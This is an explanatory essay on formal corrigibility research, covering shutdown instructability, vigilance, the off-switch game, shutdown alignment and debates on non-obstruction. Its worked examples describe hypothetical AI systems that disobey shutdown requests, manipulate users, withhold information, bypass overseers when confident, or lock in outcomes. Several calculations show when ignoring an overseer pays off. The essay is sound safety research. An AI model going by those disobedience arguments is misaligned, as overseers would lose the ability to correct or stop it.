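Carey and Everitt exclude such cases by considering only vigilance-preserving changes. A change in goal and behaviour preserves vigilance if, however the chance events turn out, an overseer who was vigilant before the change is also vigilant after it. The user in the example was vigilant before the change, because they had no reason to ask the chatbot to stop, but is not vigilant after it. If they had started asking, the change would have preserved their vigilance.

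### The theorem, and why obedience and vigilance are enough

Theorem 14 states that an AI is non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving change exactly when it is obedient and ensures the overseer's vigilance. Under the theorem, the two conditions together guarantee this non-obstruction, and neither can be dropped.

The first claim is only slightly harder to prove than Proposition 6. If an obedient AI that ensures vigilance undergoes any vigilance-preserving change, the overseer is still vigilant, by the definition of such a change. The AI is also still obedient, because obedience concerns what happens when something makes the overseer ask for shutdown, regardless of when they would have asked of their own accord. The new goal can't affect obedience, since utility comes after shutdown in the chain of causes. The four steps above therefore apply to the changed overseer, who does at least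 as well as they would under shutdown.

Obedience on distribution would not be enough here. The chatbot that ignores requests to close causes no trouble for its devoted user, because they never make such a request. If the user comes to dislike the chatbot and asks it to close, the user is being vigilant, but the chatbot keeps talking and leaves them worse off than if it had shut down.

This half of the theorem matches Turner's earlier view that corrigibility is generally enough for non-obstruction. The other half bears on Dennis's conjecture. For any AI that sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, Carey and Everitt construct a vigilance-preserving change that makes the AI worse than shutdown.

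### A goal that penalises lapses of vigilance

Suppose vigilance sometimes lapses. Let A be the set of observations after which the overseer would do better under shutdown. The constructed change leaves the overseer's behaviour as it was and gives them this goal:

U′ = −α if the observation is in A and the AI keeps running; otherwise U′ = U.

Here α is a penalty, which can be as large as necessary.

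For example, a user is tired on one evening in five. Continuing the conversation has a utility of −1 for them on those evenings and 1 on the others, and shutdown always has a utility of 0. The chatbot closes whenever they ask, but it is so entertaining that they forget to ask on one tired evening in twenty, or 1% of all evenings. Under the user's original goal, their expected utility is 0.8 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.79, which is much better than shutdown. Under a goal where continuing on a tired evening has a utility of −1,000, it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.2, which is much worse than shutdown.

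The change preserves vigilance. On the tired evenings when the user used to ask the chatbot to stop, they still do. On evenings when they aren't tired, their goal hasn't changed, so they still have no reason to ask. On the remaining evenings, they were tired but failed to ask, so there was no vigilance to preserve. A real user with so much at stake would presumably take more care, but the definition doesn't require the overseer's behaviour to improve.

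The same construction works for any AI that doesn't ensure vigilance. A lapse can happen only after an observation in A, so at least one such observation has some chance of occurring. The AI must also have some chance of running after it, because otherwise the overseer would get the same result as under shutdown and the observation would not be in A. Raising α therefore lowers E[U′] without limit, but it doesn't change what the overseer would get under shutdown, because the penalty applies only while the AI is running. If α is large enough, the AI is worse than shutdown.

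### A goal that penalises disobedience

If the AI is disobedient, there is some observation, x\*, that can actually occur and after which the AI might keep running even if something made the overseer ask it to stop. The constructed overseer always asks for shutdown after observing x\*, and otherwise behaves as before. Their new goal is:

U′ = −α if they ask for shutdown and the AI keeps running; otherwise U′ = U.

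Suppose a user gets a benefit of 1 from the chatbot every evening and never asks it to stop. On one evening in ten, the user has a headache. If they asked the chatbot to stop on one of those evenings, there would be a one in a hundred chance that it would open a new window and keep talking. This never happens, because the user never asks.

Now suppose they always ask it to stop when they have a headache, and it costs them 1,000 if the chatbot ignores them. Their expected utility is

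0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 0 − 0.01 × 1,000) = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

The user would do better if the chatbot shut down every evening, even though it disobeys them on only one evening in a thousand.

In this example, any penalty above 900 would make the chatbot obstructive. If it ignored only one headache request in a million, the penalty would have to be above 9 million. The theorem covers every goal that preserves vigilance, including goals with penalties of that size, so no rate of disobedience above zero is low enough to rule out obstruction. The same applies to lapses of vigilance. Carey and Everitt think this justifies their strict definition, because any exception leaves some overseer who suffers from not being properly in control.

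In the model, the AI's policy isn't random, so the one time in a hundred must come from chance events, such as a connection fault or an unusual phrase that the chatbot misreads. By this test, an AI that wants to obey but sometimes fails is just as obstructive as one that sometimes refuses.

### A gap in the proof, and a repair

The proof also has to show that this second change preserves vigilance, and here it has a gap that Carey and Everitt do not discuss. The proof assumes that if the overseer does not ask for shutdown after an observation other than x\*, the new goal leaves their expected utility after that observation unchanged. This is true if the observation determines whether they ask. But the model's definition also allows chance to affect the request, so the same observation could lead to a request on one occasion and not on another.

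Suppose the user tosses a coin on ordinary evenings to decide whether to ask the chatbot to stop, and the chatbot ignores 1% of those requests as well. Continuing is still worth 1. Under the original goal, the expected value of an ordinary evening is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. This is better than shutdown, so the user doesn't need to ask and is vigilant whichever way the coin falls.

Under the new goal, an ignored request has a value of −1,000. The value of an ordinary evening drops to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = −4.5. A vigilant user would now ask the chatbot to stop every time, but this one still asks only half the time. The user is therefore no longer vigilant after the change, so the change can't show that the chatbot is obstructive in the theorem's sense.

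A small alteration repairs the proof. Apply the penalty only after the chosen observation:

U′ = −α if the overseer observes x\* and the AI keeps running; otherwise U′ = U.

After x\*, the overseer always asks for shutdown, so they are vigilant. After any other observation, their goal and behaviour are unchanged, so they are as vigilant as before. The penalty still has some chance of applying, because x\* can occur and the AI might then ignore the request. A large enough α therefore makes the AI worse than shutdown, as the proof requires.

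In the headache example, the calculation stays the same because the user asked the chatbot to stop only when they had a headache. One could instead keep the original goal and assume that what the overseer observes determines what they request, but the theorem would then cover fewer overseers. The published proof contains a few misprints that don't affect the result, such as a probability of 0 where the argument needs 1.

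### What happens to Turner's counterexamples

Turner's AI that goes into hiding leaves people just as able to plant forests or paint walls as they would be without it. But it is disobedient, because it would keep running if its overseer asked it to shut down. By the theorem, it must therefore obstruct some goal. As the proof shows, an overseer who cares enough about the AI stopping when they ask would be better off if it shut down.

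The empowering AI that nobody can switch off fails in the same way, however much it helps with everything else. So does the AI that obeys its first message and ignores all later ones. The AI that hands over some money and then shuts off meets both conditions, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. It is obedient because, if the overseer's request comes after the gift, it shuts down whether or not they ask. The overseer is vigilant because the outcome is never worse than shutdown.

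Turner and Dennis could therefore both be right about different sets of goals. Turner's examples work for goals about forests, walls and most other things in the world, but they fail once the set of goals also includes strong enough preferences about whether the AI obeys.

### Why the theorem only partly confirms the conjecture

Carey and Everitt introduce the theorem as settling Turner's and Dennis's conjectures, but conclude that it "partly confirms" Dennis's. Their reason is that a non-obstructive AI has to be obedient and ensure vigilance but need not be cautious, so it need not be shutdown instructable. For example, it could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be a disaster.

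An AI can also meet the theorem's two conditions without being corrigible in Turner's sense. Suppose a chatbot always closes when asked but blocks every attempt to change its programming, and its users are always vigilant. The chatbot meets both conditions, so it is non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving change. However, Turner's definition requires an AI to let the overseer change its policy, and this one doesn't. The secretive chatbot is another awkward case, at least if withholding information to avoid shutdown counts as manipulation.

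The chatbot that can't be reprogrammed is arguably not a serious exception, because its overseer can shut it down and build a better one, which may be all that correction needs to achieve. The secretive chatbot is harder to dismiss, because users who don't know which conversations are bad for them won't know when to stop it or that they need a better one.

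## The view that knowing the overseer's values can replace obedience

Obedience lets an overseer stop an AI that is doing something they don't want. An AI that already knew what they wanted could stop without being told, and it might sometimes serve them better by ignoring a mistaken order. Designers could then aim for an AI that works out its overseer's values and acts on them, obeying only when obedience serves those values.

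Such an AI would also need less supervision. Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, because the overseer has to request shutdown whenever it is needed. An AI that understood its overseer well enough could work unattended for a month.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that tries to maximise its overseer's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The AI has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the overseer. It can propose the plan and wait for the overseer to either let it continue or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

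Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the overseer and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The overseer knows which. The expected values are:

- acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to the overseer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the overseer allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The AI gains 4 compared with acting immediately, since it avoids a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

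The AI defers only because the overseer's decision carries information about the plan's value. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of that value, waiting would have an expected value of only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the AI would do better to disable the switch and act.

The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to maximise a person's utility and learns about that utility from what the person does. Unlike the designs based on utility indifference, a CIRL system can have a positive reason to keep its off switch working, without anyone adding a special reward for shutting down.

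### Overseers who make mistakes

Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e. They stop a good plan in 0.6e of cases and allow a bad one in 0.4e, so each kind of mistake costs 10 and the value of deferring falls to

6 − 6e − 4e = 6 − 10e.

Acting immediately is still worth 2, so the AI does better by ignoring the overseer once e exceeds 0.4.

If the AI puts the probability that the plan is good at p, and p is at least a half, acting immediately is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, which means the AI defers only to an overseer who is less likely to be wrong than it is. An AI that is 60% sure of its plan will defer to someone who errs once in fifty decisions, but if it becomes 99% sure, it will stop deferring to the same person.

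Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They also prove that an AI that is certain of the plan's value should defer only to a perfectly rational overseer. In their own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the AI still has more reason to defer when it is less certain or the overseer is less error-prone.

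The argument for disobedience becomes stronger if the AI can learn from several decisions. Suppose an overseer answers the same question three times, with an independent one in five chance of error each time. An AI that obeys the last answer is right 80% of the time, while one that follows the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The majority-following AI disobeys the last answer in 16% of cases, and its disobedience helps the overseer in four out of five of them.

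Carey and Everitt cite Smitha Milli and colleagues' *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) for the point that a CIRL system may ignore instructions from a less rational person. This can be an advantage if the AI has the right model of that person's mistakes. But the calculation with three answers assumes that the overseer's preference stayed the same. If the overseer changed their mind before the last answer, the AI would treat the change as a mistake and follow the earlier answers.

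### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An AI may also have good reason not to defer to an overseer who never makes a mistake on their own evidence. Suppose an AI proposes to spray a field. It knows whether the tank contains a strong or a mild pesticide, each equally likely, but it can't tell the overseer. The overseer knows something about the weather, which is equally likely to be calm, breezy or stormy. The value of spraying is:

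| Pesticide | Calm | Breezy | Stormy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | −12 | −12 |
| Mild | 6 | 6 | −3 |

At first, the overseer knows only whether there will be a storm. The best arrangement is for the AI to always ask and the overseer to refuse only in a storm. This gives an average of 6 with the strong pesticide and 4 with the mild one, or 5 overall.

Then the overseer buys a wind gauge and starts refusing in breezy weather too, because the strong pesticide would do more harm than the mild one would do good. If the AI has the mild pesticide, asking is now worth only 2, while spraying without asking is worth 3, so it is best for the AI to ask only when it has the strong pesticide. The overall average rises to 6.5, but the AI asks half as often, even though the overseer is better informed.

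In this example, the overseer benefits when the AI bypasses them. But an off switch exists to prevent such bypassing, and an overseer who saw the AI spraying in a breeze could not tell whether it had judged correctly.

### Shutdown alignment

Carey and Everitt give a formal version of an AI that stops when it should, whether or not anyone asks. An AI is shutdown aligned if, for every observation x that the overseer might make before deciding whether to request shutdown,

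E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies P(S = 0 | x) = 1.

As before, U is the overseer's utility, U₀ is their utility under shutdown, and S = 0 means that the AI shuts down. The overseer's request does not appear in the definition. An AI can also shut down more often than necessary and still be shutdown aligned.

Equivalently, an AI is shutdown-aligned exactly when E[U | x] ≥ E[U₀ | x] after every possible observation x, because the two expectations are equal whenever the AI is certain to shut down. In other words, whatever the overseer observes, the expected value of what the AI will do is at least as high as that of shutdown.

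A shutdown-aligned AI is beneficial if it is also cautious (Proposition 8). The proof ends in the same way as that of Proposition 6. Every shutdown instructable AI is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9), because a vigilant overseer asks for every shutdown they need and an obedient AI carries it out.

Shutdown alignment therefore gives the same guarantee as instructability for the overseer's actual goal, without requiring the AI to obey. The equivalent definition also implies that the overseer of a shutdown-aligned AI is always vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. They can't fail to request a shutdown that would be better for them, because shutdown would not be better whatever they had observed.

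### When a shutdown-aligned AI has to obey

In some circumstances, an AI might be able to stop at the right times only by listening to its overseer. Theorem 10 in Carey and Everitt's paper gives four conditions under which a shutdown-aligned AI must be *weakly* shutdown instructable, meaning that it ensures vigilance, is cautious and obeys every request the overseer really makes:

1. The AI does not always shut down.
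2. Its second decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. It is uncertain about the overseer's values. If there is any chance that the overseer requests shutdown or fails to be vigilant, then whatever the AI has observed by its second decision, there must be some chance that shutdown is better for the overseer.
4. The AI is cautious.

The idea is appealing. If someone asks a chatbot to stop and it can't rule out that they are right, it risks running when it should have stopped if it continues. Shutdown alignment allows no such risk, so the chatbot has to stop.

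However, the formal uncertainty condition is far too demanding. On the overseer's evidence, a shutdown-aligned AI's behaviour is never worse than shutdown, so there is never a chance that shutdown is better in the sense the condition requires. The condition can hold only if the overseer is always vigilant and never requests shutdown. The theorem is then trivially true, because an AI that never receives a shutdown request never disobeys one. It doesn't establish what the AI would do if somebody asked it to stop.

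The respect-obey chatbot doesn't manipulate its users and does what they ask, but it still fails the condition. Half its users ask it to stop. When a user tells it to carry on, it can infer that the user is benefiting, so there is no chance that shutdown would be better.

Carey and Everitt's informal description suggests a more useful condition. Suppose the condition applied only to observations that are compatible with a request or a lapse of vigilance, and compared letting the AI continue with stopping it. Suppose also that shutdown alignment required the AI to stop whenever continuing would be worse on the overseer's evidence. Then the argument about the chatbot would work, because a request would leave the AI with some doubt, and any doubt would require it to stop.

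This version is easy to satisfy in one respect, because a one in a million chance that the overseer is right is enough. But it relies on the AI treating that chance as decisive, which an AI that maximises expected utility would not do. In the off-switch game, suppose the overseer has an error rate of 0.45 and tries to stop the plan. The AI should now think that the plan has about a 55% chance of being good:

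0.6 × 0.45 ÷ (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) ≈ 0.55.

Continuing has an expected value of about 1, so the AI continues despite a 45% chance that the overseer is right. Uncertainty about values therefore isn't enough to make an AI obey, because the AI also has to refuse to gamble on being right. If it becomes certain of the overseer's values, as supporters of this approach might hope, even the more useful condition may no longer apply.

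### A chatbot that manipulates its users and does the opposite of what they ask

Carey and Everitt's reply to shutdown alignment uses a chatbot that serves its users' values while disobeying every request. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, sets out the rules of the example. The users' payoffs are the same as before, but users whom the chatbot manipulates ask for the opposite of what is good for them. The "manipulate-invert" chatbot manipulates everyone and then does the opposite of what they ask:

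| Effect of continuing | Request after manipulation | What the chatbot does | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| User gains 1 | Stop | Continues | 1 |
| User loses 1 | Carry on | Stops | 0 |

The average is 0.5, the same as for the respect-obey chatbot. The manipulative chatbot is also cautious and shutdown aligned, because it always stops when stopping is better. Its disobedience is the only reason it is not shutdown instructable.

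According to Proposition 15, an AI like this can be obstructive even for changes that preserve vigilance. Suppose users stop caring about the conversation and just want the chatbot to obey them, but their requests follow the same rule as before. The published paper gives their expected utility as −1 with the chatbot and 0 under shutdown. These figures don't follow from the payoff function printed beside them, which makes the user's utility equal to their request (1 for "carry on", 0 for "stop"), so the average is 0.5 whether the chatbot runs or not.

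The figures are correct if users get 1 when the chatbot does what they ask and −1 when it doesn't. The manipulative chatbot always does the opposite of what they ask, so they always get −1. If it shut down for everyone instead, the half who asked it to stop would get 1 and the half who asked it to carry on would get −1, so the average would be 0. Vigilance still holds, because the users who would do better under shutdown have requested it. Those who said "carry on" get a shutdown anyway, so they lose nothing by not asking for one. The proposition therefore holds with this payoff.

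A supporter of value learning could object that the chatbot no longer knows its users' values. If it did, it would know that they wanted obedience, and it would obey. This objection fairly describes what went wrong, but the chatbot still couldn't have avoided it. It can respond to a new goal only if the goal changes what its users do, and these users make the same requests as before, so it has no sign that anything has changed.

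The example also doesn't depend on people valuing obedience for its own sake. Suppose users keep their original goals but become immune to manipulation. They ask for what is good for them, but the chatbot still does the opposite, stopping the conversations they enjoy and continuing the ones that harm them. Their expected utility is 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is worse than shutdown, while the respect-obey chatbot would still give them 0.5. The users who are harmed have all asked the chatbot to stop, so they are vigilant.

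Carey and Everitt add that shutdown alignment might guarantee non-obstruction for some other, narrower set of changes. But instructability would guarantee it for that set too, because every shutdown instructable AI is shutdown aligned. An overseer therefore never loses a guarantee of non-obstruction by having an instructable AI, and gains one for changes that preserve vigilance.

### An AI with the wrong model of its overseer

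An AI that maximises its users' expected utility has no reason to prefer the respect-obey chatbot to the manipulative one, since both achieve an average utility of 0.5, the highest possible. If manipulation brought even a tiny benefit, the AI would manipulate them. CIRL therefore doesn't automatically produce an honest or obedient AI.

Proposition 18 gives conditions under which a CIRL system is at least shutdown aligned. The AI must be able to work out the overseer's values from what it observes, and must know everything else the overseer knew when deciding whether to request shutdown. Its second decision must control whether it shuts down. The overseer must also never request shutdown when continuing would be better. This last condition excludes the toddler and any other overseer who might press the button by mistake, so obeying a request never leaves the overseer worse off.

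The supplement to Carey and Everitt's paper gives an example of what can happen if the AI's model of the overseer is wrong. The overseer has one of three equally likely preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2, where 0 is a preference for shutdown. If the AI manipulates the overseer, the number the overseer reports moves up by one, going back to 0 after 2. For a different kind of overseer, the number would move up by two. The AI can find the true preference by reversing the shift, but only if it knows which kind of overseer it has.

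An AI that doesn't manipulate anyone gets 2/3 on average, because it earns 1 for each of the two preferences that involve doing something and 0 for shutdown. Carey and Everitt say that a CIRL system gets more than 2/3 if it has the right model, but −2/3 if it has the wrong one.

The second figure doesn't follow from the example's payoff formula. The formula appears to add 1 for manipulating the overseer if the AI keeps running. If so, a correct action after manipulation is worth 2, and an incorrect one is worth 0 instead of −1. The AI then gets 4/3 with the right model and 0 with the wrong one, which is no worse than shutdown.

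A smaller bonus would make the AI worse than shutdown. With a bonus of 0.1, the AI gets about 0.73 if its model is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. But the smaller bonus creates another problem. Suppose the overseer wants shutdown, and manipulation moves their report from 0 to 2. An AI that expects a shift of 1 corrects the report to 1 and takes the wrong action. The overseer loses 0.9 without requesting shutdown, so they aren't vigilant.

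Carey and Everitt present the example as obstruction under a change that preserves vigilance, but neither version of the payoff gives that result. With the bonus of 1, the change preserves vigilance but the AI isn't obstructive, and with the bonus of 0.1, the AI is worse than shutdown but the change doesn't preserve vigilance. The example of the chatbot whose users become immune to manipulation illustrates the intended point without this problem.

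The smaller bonus also means the AI has to be more confident before it takes the risk. With a bonus of 1, it should manipulate the overseer if it thinks one model is even slightly more likely than the other. With a bonus of 0.1, it should do so only if it is more than 95% sure of its model. A careful AI would often stay honest, and the harm would come from one that was confident and mistaken. An instruction to stop would be especially useful in that case, but the AI would interpret it through the same mistaken model.

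### A guarantee about acting without asking

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) prove a result that seems to support letting an AI decide when to defer. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, while the overseer chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The overseer can shut the AI down or change its action only if the AI asks and the overseer has chosen to oversee. Under the paper's conditions, if switching from asking to acting in one situation is at least as good for the AI, the switch can't make the overseer worse off.

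The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single quantity, the potential, changes by the amount either player gains or loses by changing only their own policy. When the AI gains by acting without asking, the potential rises by the same amount. The overseer's value is the potential plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. The second assumption, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that this term doesn't fall when the AI stops asking.

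Under both assumptions, neither the potential nor the extra term falls, so their sum, the overseer's value, doesn't fall. In the main case that Overman and Bayati study, the AI and the overseer have the same reward, so anything that benefits one benefits the other.

This supports the view that an AI with the right values can safely act without asking, but it assumes those values instead of showing how an AI could acquire them. The designers specify which actions are unsafe and set the penalties for asking and overseeing. If they leave a dangerous action off the list, the AI will treat it as harmless and the overseer's formal reward won't penalize it. The overseer also can't step in unless the AI asks. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study what would make an AI defer voluntarily.

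The ask-burden assumption also excludes some overseers who value being consulted. Suppose acting alone raises the potential by 1, but the overseer loses 3 because they wanted the AI to ask. If the AI's reward doesn't include that loss, the AI gains 1 by acting alone while the overseer loses 2 overall. This resembles the problem with the manipulative chatbot, whose users wanted it to obey them.

Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee weakens gradually if the two rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ at every step, a change that benefits the AI can lower the overseer's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40. In their simulated grid, where the AI has to avoid lava, the penalty for one unsafe action is 50. Even a small difference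 in values could therefore allow a loss almost as large as the penalty for an accident that the oversight was meant to prevent.

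## The view that non-obstruction misses what corrigibility is for

Joe Collman, Rohin Shah and Aran Nayebi raise doubts about whether non-obstruction is the right goal, whereas the earlier disagreements were mostly about how to achieve it. Collman argues that non-obstruction forbids some of the most useful things an AI could do. Shah thinks people should want corrigibility because it makes AI systems actively helpful, which is more than leaving nobody worse off. Nayebi proves that an AI can be corrigible and still be bad for its overseer, or incorrigible and still be good for them.

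If non-obstruction is the wrong standard, it matters less whether an AI could meet it without being corrigible. People would want corrigibility for other purposes, which a non-obstructive AI might not serve.

### How non-obstruction can protect a mistake

Non-obstruction forbids a loss on any goal in the set. Collman therefore thought it was a bad rule if people are already on course to do extremely well on a few goals and badly on the rest.

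Turner drew the line for attainable utility without the AI as nearly flat, but Collman expected it to have tall spikes, because people may become very good at achieving a goal and still choose the wrong one. For example, they might settle on a payoff function that leaves out something most of their possible goals value. They would sacrifice that thing completely while pursuing the function, and realise only later that they had wanted it.

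Collman's illustration was a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. Suppose people might turn out to have any of 100 goals but, without the AI, they will mistakenly build the hairstyle utopia whichever goal they have. The scores are out of 100:

| | Hairstyle goal | Each of the other 99 goals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 95 | 20 |
| AI slightly improves the hairstyle utopia | 96 | 20 |
| AI helps people reflect before they build anything | 94 | 30 |

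Compared with having no AI, the second row is a change of (+1, 0, ..., 0) and the third is a change of (−1, +10, ..., +10). Non-obstruction permits the first change and forbids the second. Collman, whose numbers these are, wrote that giving an AI an incentive to prefer the first change "is asking for trouble".

Reflecting first lowers the hairstyle enthusiasts' score, even though they could still build the same utopia afterward. Collman's explanation was that the highest score may be attainable only by starting early. The AI can't let the enthusiasts start early while everyone else waits, because people behave the same way until they have reflected, whichever of the 100 goals they have.

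The AI may even have to act before people can discover their mistake. Turner wanted his condition to hold at every later point as well as at the start, which creates the following problem:

1. Today, people without the AI would go on to build the hairstyle utopia. The AI must therefore secure at least 95 for the hairstyle goal.
2. Suppose the AI leaves the decision open until people see their mistake. From then on, they would choose something better if the AI were off, so the AI has to let them. But by then even an overseer with the hairstyle goal can get only 94, so the AI has broken the first requirement.
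3. The AI can meet both requirements by making the hairstyle utopia irreversible before anyone sees the mistake. After that, switching the AI off wouldn't help with any goal.

The AI would then be locking in a result that it expected most people to regret.

This conclusion holds only if the AI can't make up for what is lost through reflection. If it could speed up the building work enough to bring the hairstyle score back to 96 after a period of reflection, reflection would be non-obstructive too. Turner similarly said that there are many ways to improve on the baseline, and that one of the simplest is to make people better at achieving things in general. But the AI would have to make up the loss on every goal in the set, which becomes harder as the set grows.

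One commenter suggested that people could tell the AI, as soon as it starts, that their goals aren't on a spike. Collman replied that this would be a claim about their competence, not their goals, because they would be promising never to aim at the wrong target. People about to build the hairstyle utopia by mistake could make that promise sincerely.

### When helpful information counts as obstruction

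In Collman's other main example, an AI knows something its overseer would like to know. The overseer has either goal P or goal Q but can't yet tell which, so they follow the same plan in both cases. That plan scores 100 if the goal is Q and 40 if it is P. The AI knows of another plan that scores 99 for Q and 90 for P.

If the two goals are equally likely, the new plan raises the overseer's expected score from 70 to 94.5, so they would want to hear about it. But an overseer whose goal is really Q doesn't know that yet, so they would also switch to the new plan, and their score would fall from 100 to 99. Telling the overseer about the plan therefore obstructs Q, so a non-obstructive AI must not tell them about it.

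This case is more awkward for Turner than the hairstyle utopia. He argued that a non-obstructive AI can't harmfully manipulate its overseer. Here the AI hides a plan in order to control what the overseer does, which looks a lot like manipulation. But it isn't harmful by Turner's definition, because the overseer would never have heard of the plan without the AI either, and so is no worse off.

### Turner's replies and the 98% margin

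Turner agreed that non-obstruction allows only improvements that don't make any goal harder to achieve, and that people should aim for something better. He disagreed about the spikes because he still thought people could find reasonable ways to pursue most goals.

The hairstyle example avoids this reply by assuming that people make the same mistake whatever their goal. Collman thought a single mistake of that size was very unlikely. He expected many narrower spikes, each at the expense of a small group of similar goals. Non-obstruction would still require the AI to protect every such group.

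Turner replied more generally that he had never meant non-obstruction as a rule for choosing an AI's policy. It would be extremely hard to calculate, and he offered it as a way to understand what people want from corrigibility. He said it was no more a method for making AI safe than Kepler's laws are a method for getting to the moon. Collman answered that the condition must still be some kind of constraint, and that it ruled out things people would want an AI to do.

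Turner's reply is a good reason not to build an AI that follows the rule literally, but it doesn't deal with the example about P and Q. If non-obstruction explains why people want corrigibility, useful and honest advice shouldn't count as a harm under it. Turner thought that odd combinations of an AI and an overseer mattered little for real systems, but Collman expected cases like this to be common, because an AI will often know more than its overseer.

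After discussing the problem, they agreed on a small margin for losses. Collman gave the example of an AI that has to preserve at least 98% of the baseline value for each goal:

V(P, on) ≥ 0.98 × V(P, off) for every P in S.

Turner's original definition already allowed a very small loss. Collman thought the margin would leave room for a long period of reflection. Thinking for a few thousand years might mean quite a large loss for a goal in absolute terms, but under likely conditions the loss would be less than 2% of everything attainable.

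The margin works for both examples. The hairstyle goal has a baseline of 95, so the AI may let it fall to 93.1, and reflection lowers it only to 94. In the other example, the new plan scores 99 for Q, above the minimum of 98, so the AI can tell the overseer about it.

Both examples pass because the losses happen to be small. If the new plan scored 97 for Q, the AI would have to keep quiet again, however much the plan helped with P. The margin also allows smaller losses for goals that start low. A goal can lose one point if its baseline is 50, but only 0.4 if its baseline is 20. Some goals would lose far more than 2% from a long delay. An overseer who wants to see a cathedral finished in their lifetime can't wait a thousand years for everyone else to reflect, so designers would have to leave that goal out of the set or give up the delay.

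A percentage also makes sense only on a scale with a fixed zero. Adding 900 to every hairstyle score wouldn't change what the enthusiasts prefer, but it would raise the baseline to 995 and the permitted loss from 1.9 points to 19.9. If the baseline were −10, 98% of it would be −9.8, so the AI would have to make the overseer better off to meet the threshold. One way to avoid this is to score every goal from 0 for its worst outcome to 100 for its best. Collman wanted a method for working out the right margin for a given set of goals but didn't have one.

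The margin permits reflection but doesn't favour it, since it also permits improving the hairstyle utopia. Collman first proposed choosing whatever maximises total attainable utility across all the goals. This rule favours reflection, which gains 989 points in total, over improving the utopia, which gains one. But it would also favour a plan that cut the hairstyle score from 95 to 5 over doing nothing, if the plan raised each of the other 99 scores by one point. People who really had the hairstyle goal would lose almost everything. Collman later decided that his proposal missed the point, because it looked nothing like corrigibility.

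### Why Shah expects more from corrigibility

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the argument with Turner while preparing a summary of it for a newsletter. Like Turner, he started from the premise that it is hard to say what people's goals are. People might then want an AI that would be good whatever their goals were. But they might not know how to make it infer those goals well, and so settle for one that leaves them in control of which goals to pursue in the future.

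Non-obstruction is one way to express this aim. Shah thought a better way was to say that the AI should preserve people's "option value", or keep their future choices open. He didn't define this formally, but Collman's example suggests how the two standards might differ. An AI that locks in the hairstyle utopia doesn't lower any score, because people were going to build it anyway. But it removes their chance to change their minds. An AI that preserved option value would try to keep that chance open.

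Shah also thought that corrigibility usually achieves more than non-obstruction. If an AI acts slowly enough, its overseer can keep correcting it until it does what they want. For example, no overseer would let Turner's AI keep hurting one random person each day for long. They could change it so that it stopped, then change it again so that it did something useful. After enough corrections, they might be much better off than if they had never had it.

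Turner replied that this depends on what "corrigibility" means. He agreed that corrigibility in Christiano's broad sense gives people more than non-obstruction. But he said that corrigibility in his own narrower sense gives them non-obstruction at best, and perhaps not even that if the AI acts too fast. Shah accepted the exception for fast AI systems but maintained that correcting a slow one would usually make it helpful.

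They also disagreed about how widely Turner's framework applies. Shah thought it was most useful if the main danger comes from AI systems that maximise the wrong reward, which he didn't consider the best way to think about the problem. He was more interested in designing an AI that would leave people in control in any environment, whereas attainable utility depends on the particular environment. Turner answered that his analysis covers the consequences of any policy, whatever produced it. He also thought the analysis gave people a reason to want an AI with good intentions, since they would need to know less about the environment to expect a good result.

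### A model of repeated correction

Shah's formal evidence came from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model contains a person and a robot, in a world with a number of features that the person cares about. It makes four main assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each feature.
- Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature eventually means having less of another.
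- The person can change the world only through the robot.
- The robot gradually maximises a substitute for the person's utility, called a proxy, which leaves out at least one of the features.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The designers' utility is the sum of these four features, and the sum of the features' squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

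Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The designers' utility is 16. The robot might then shift resources evenly towards the two features in its proxy:

| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 20 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 |

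The highest possible utility is 20. The robot does some good at first, but it keeps going because its proxy score keeps rising, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

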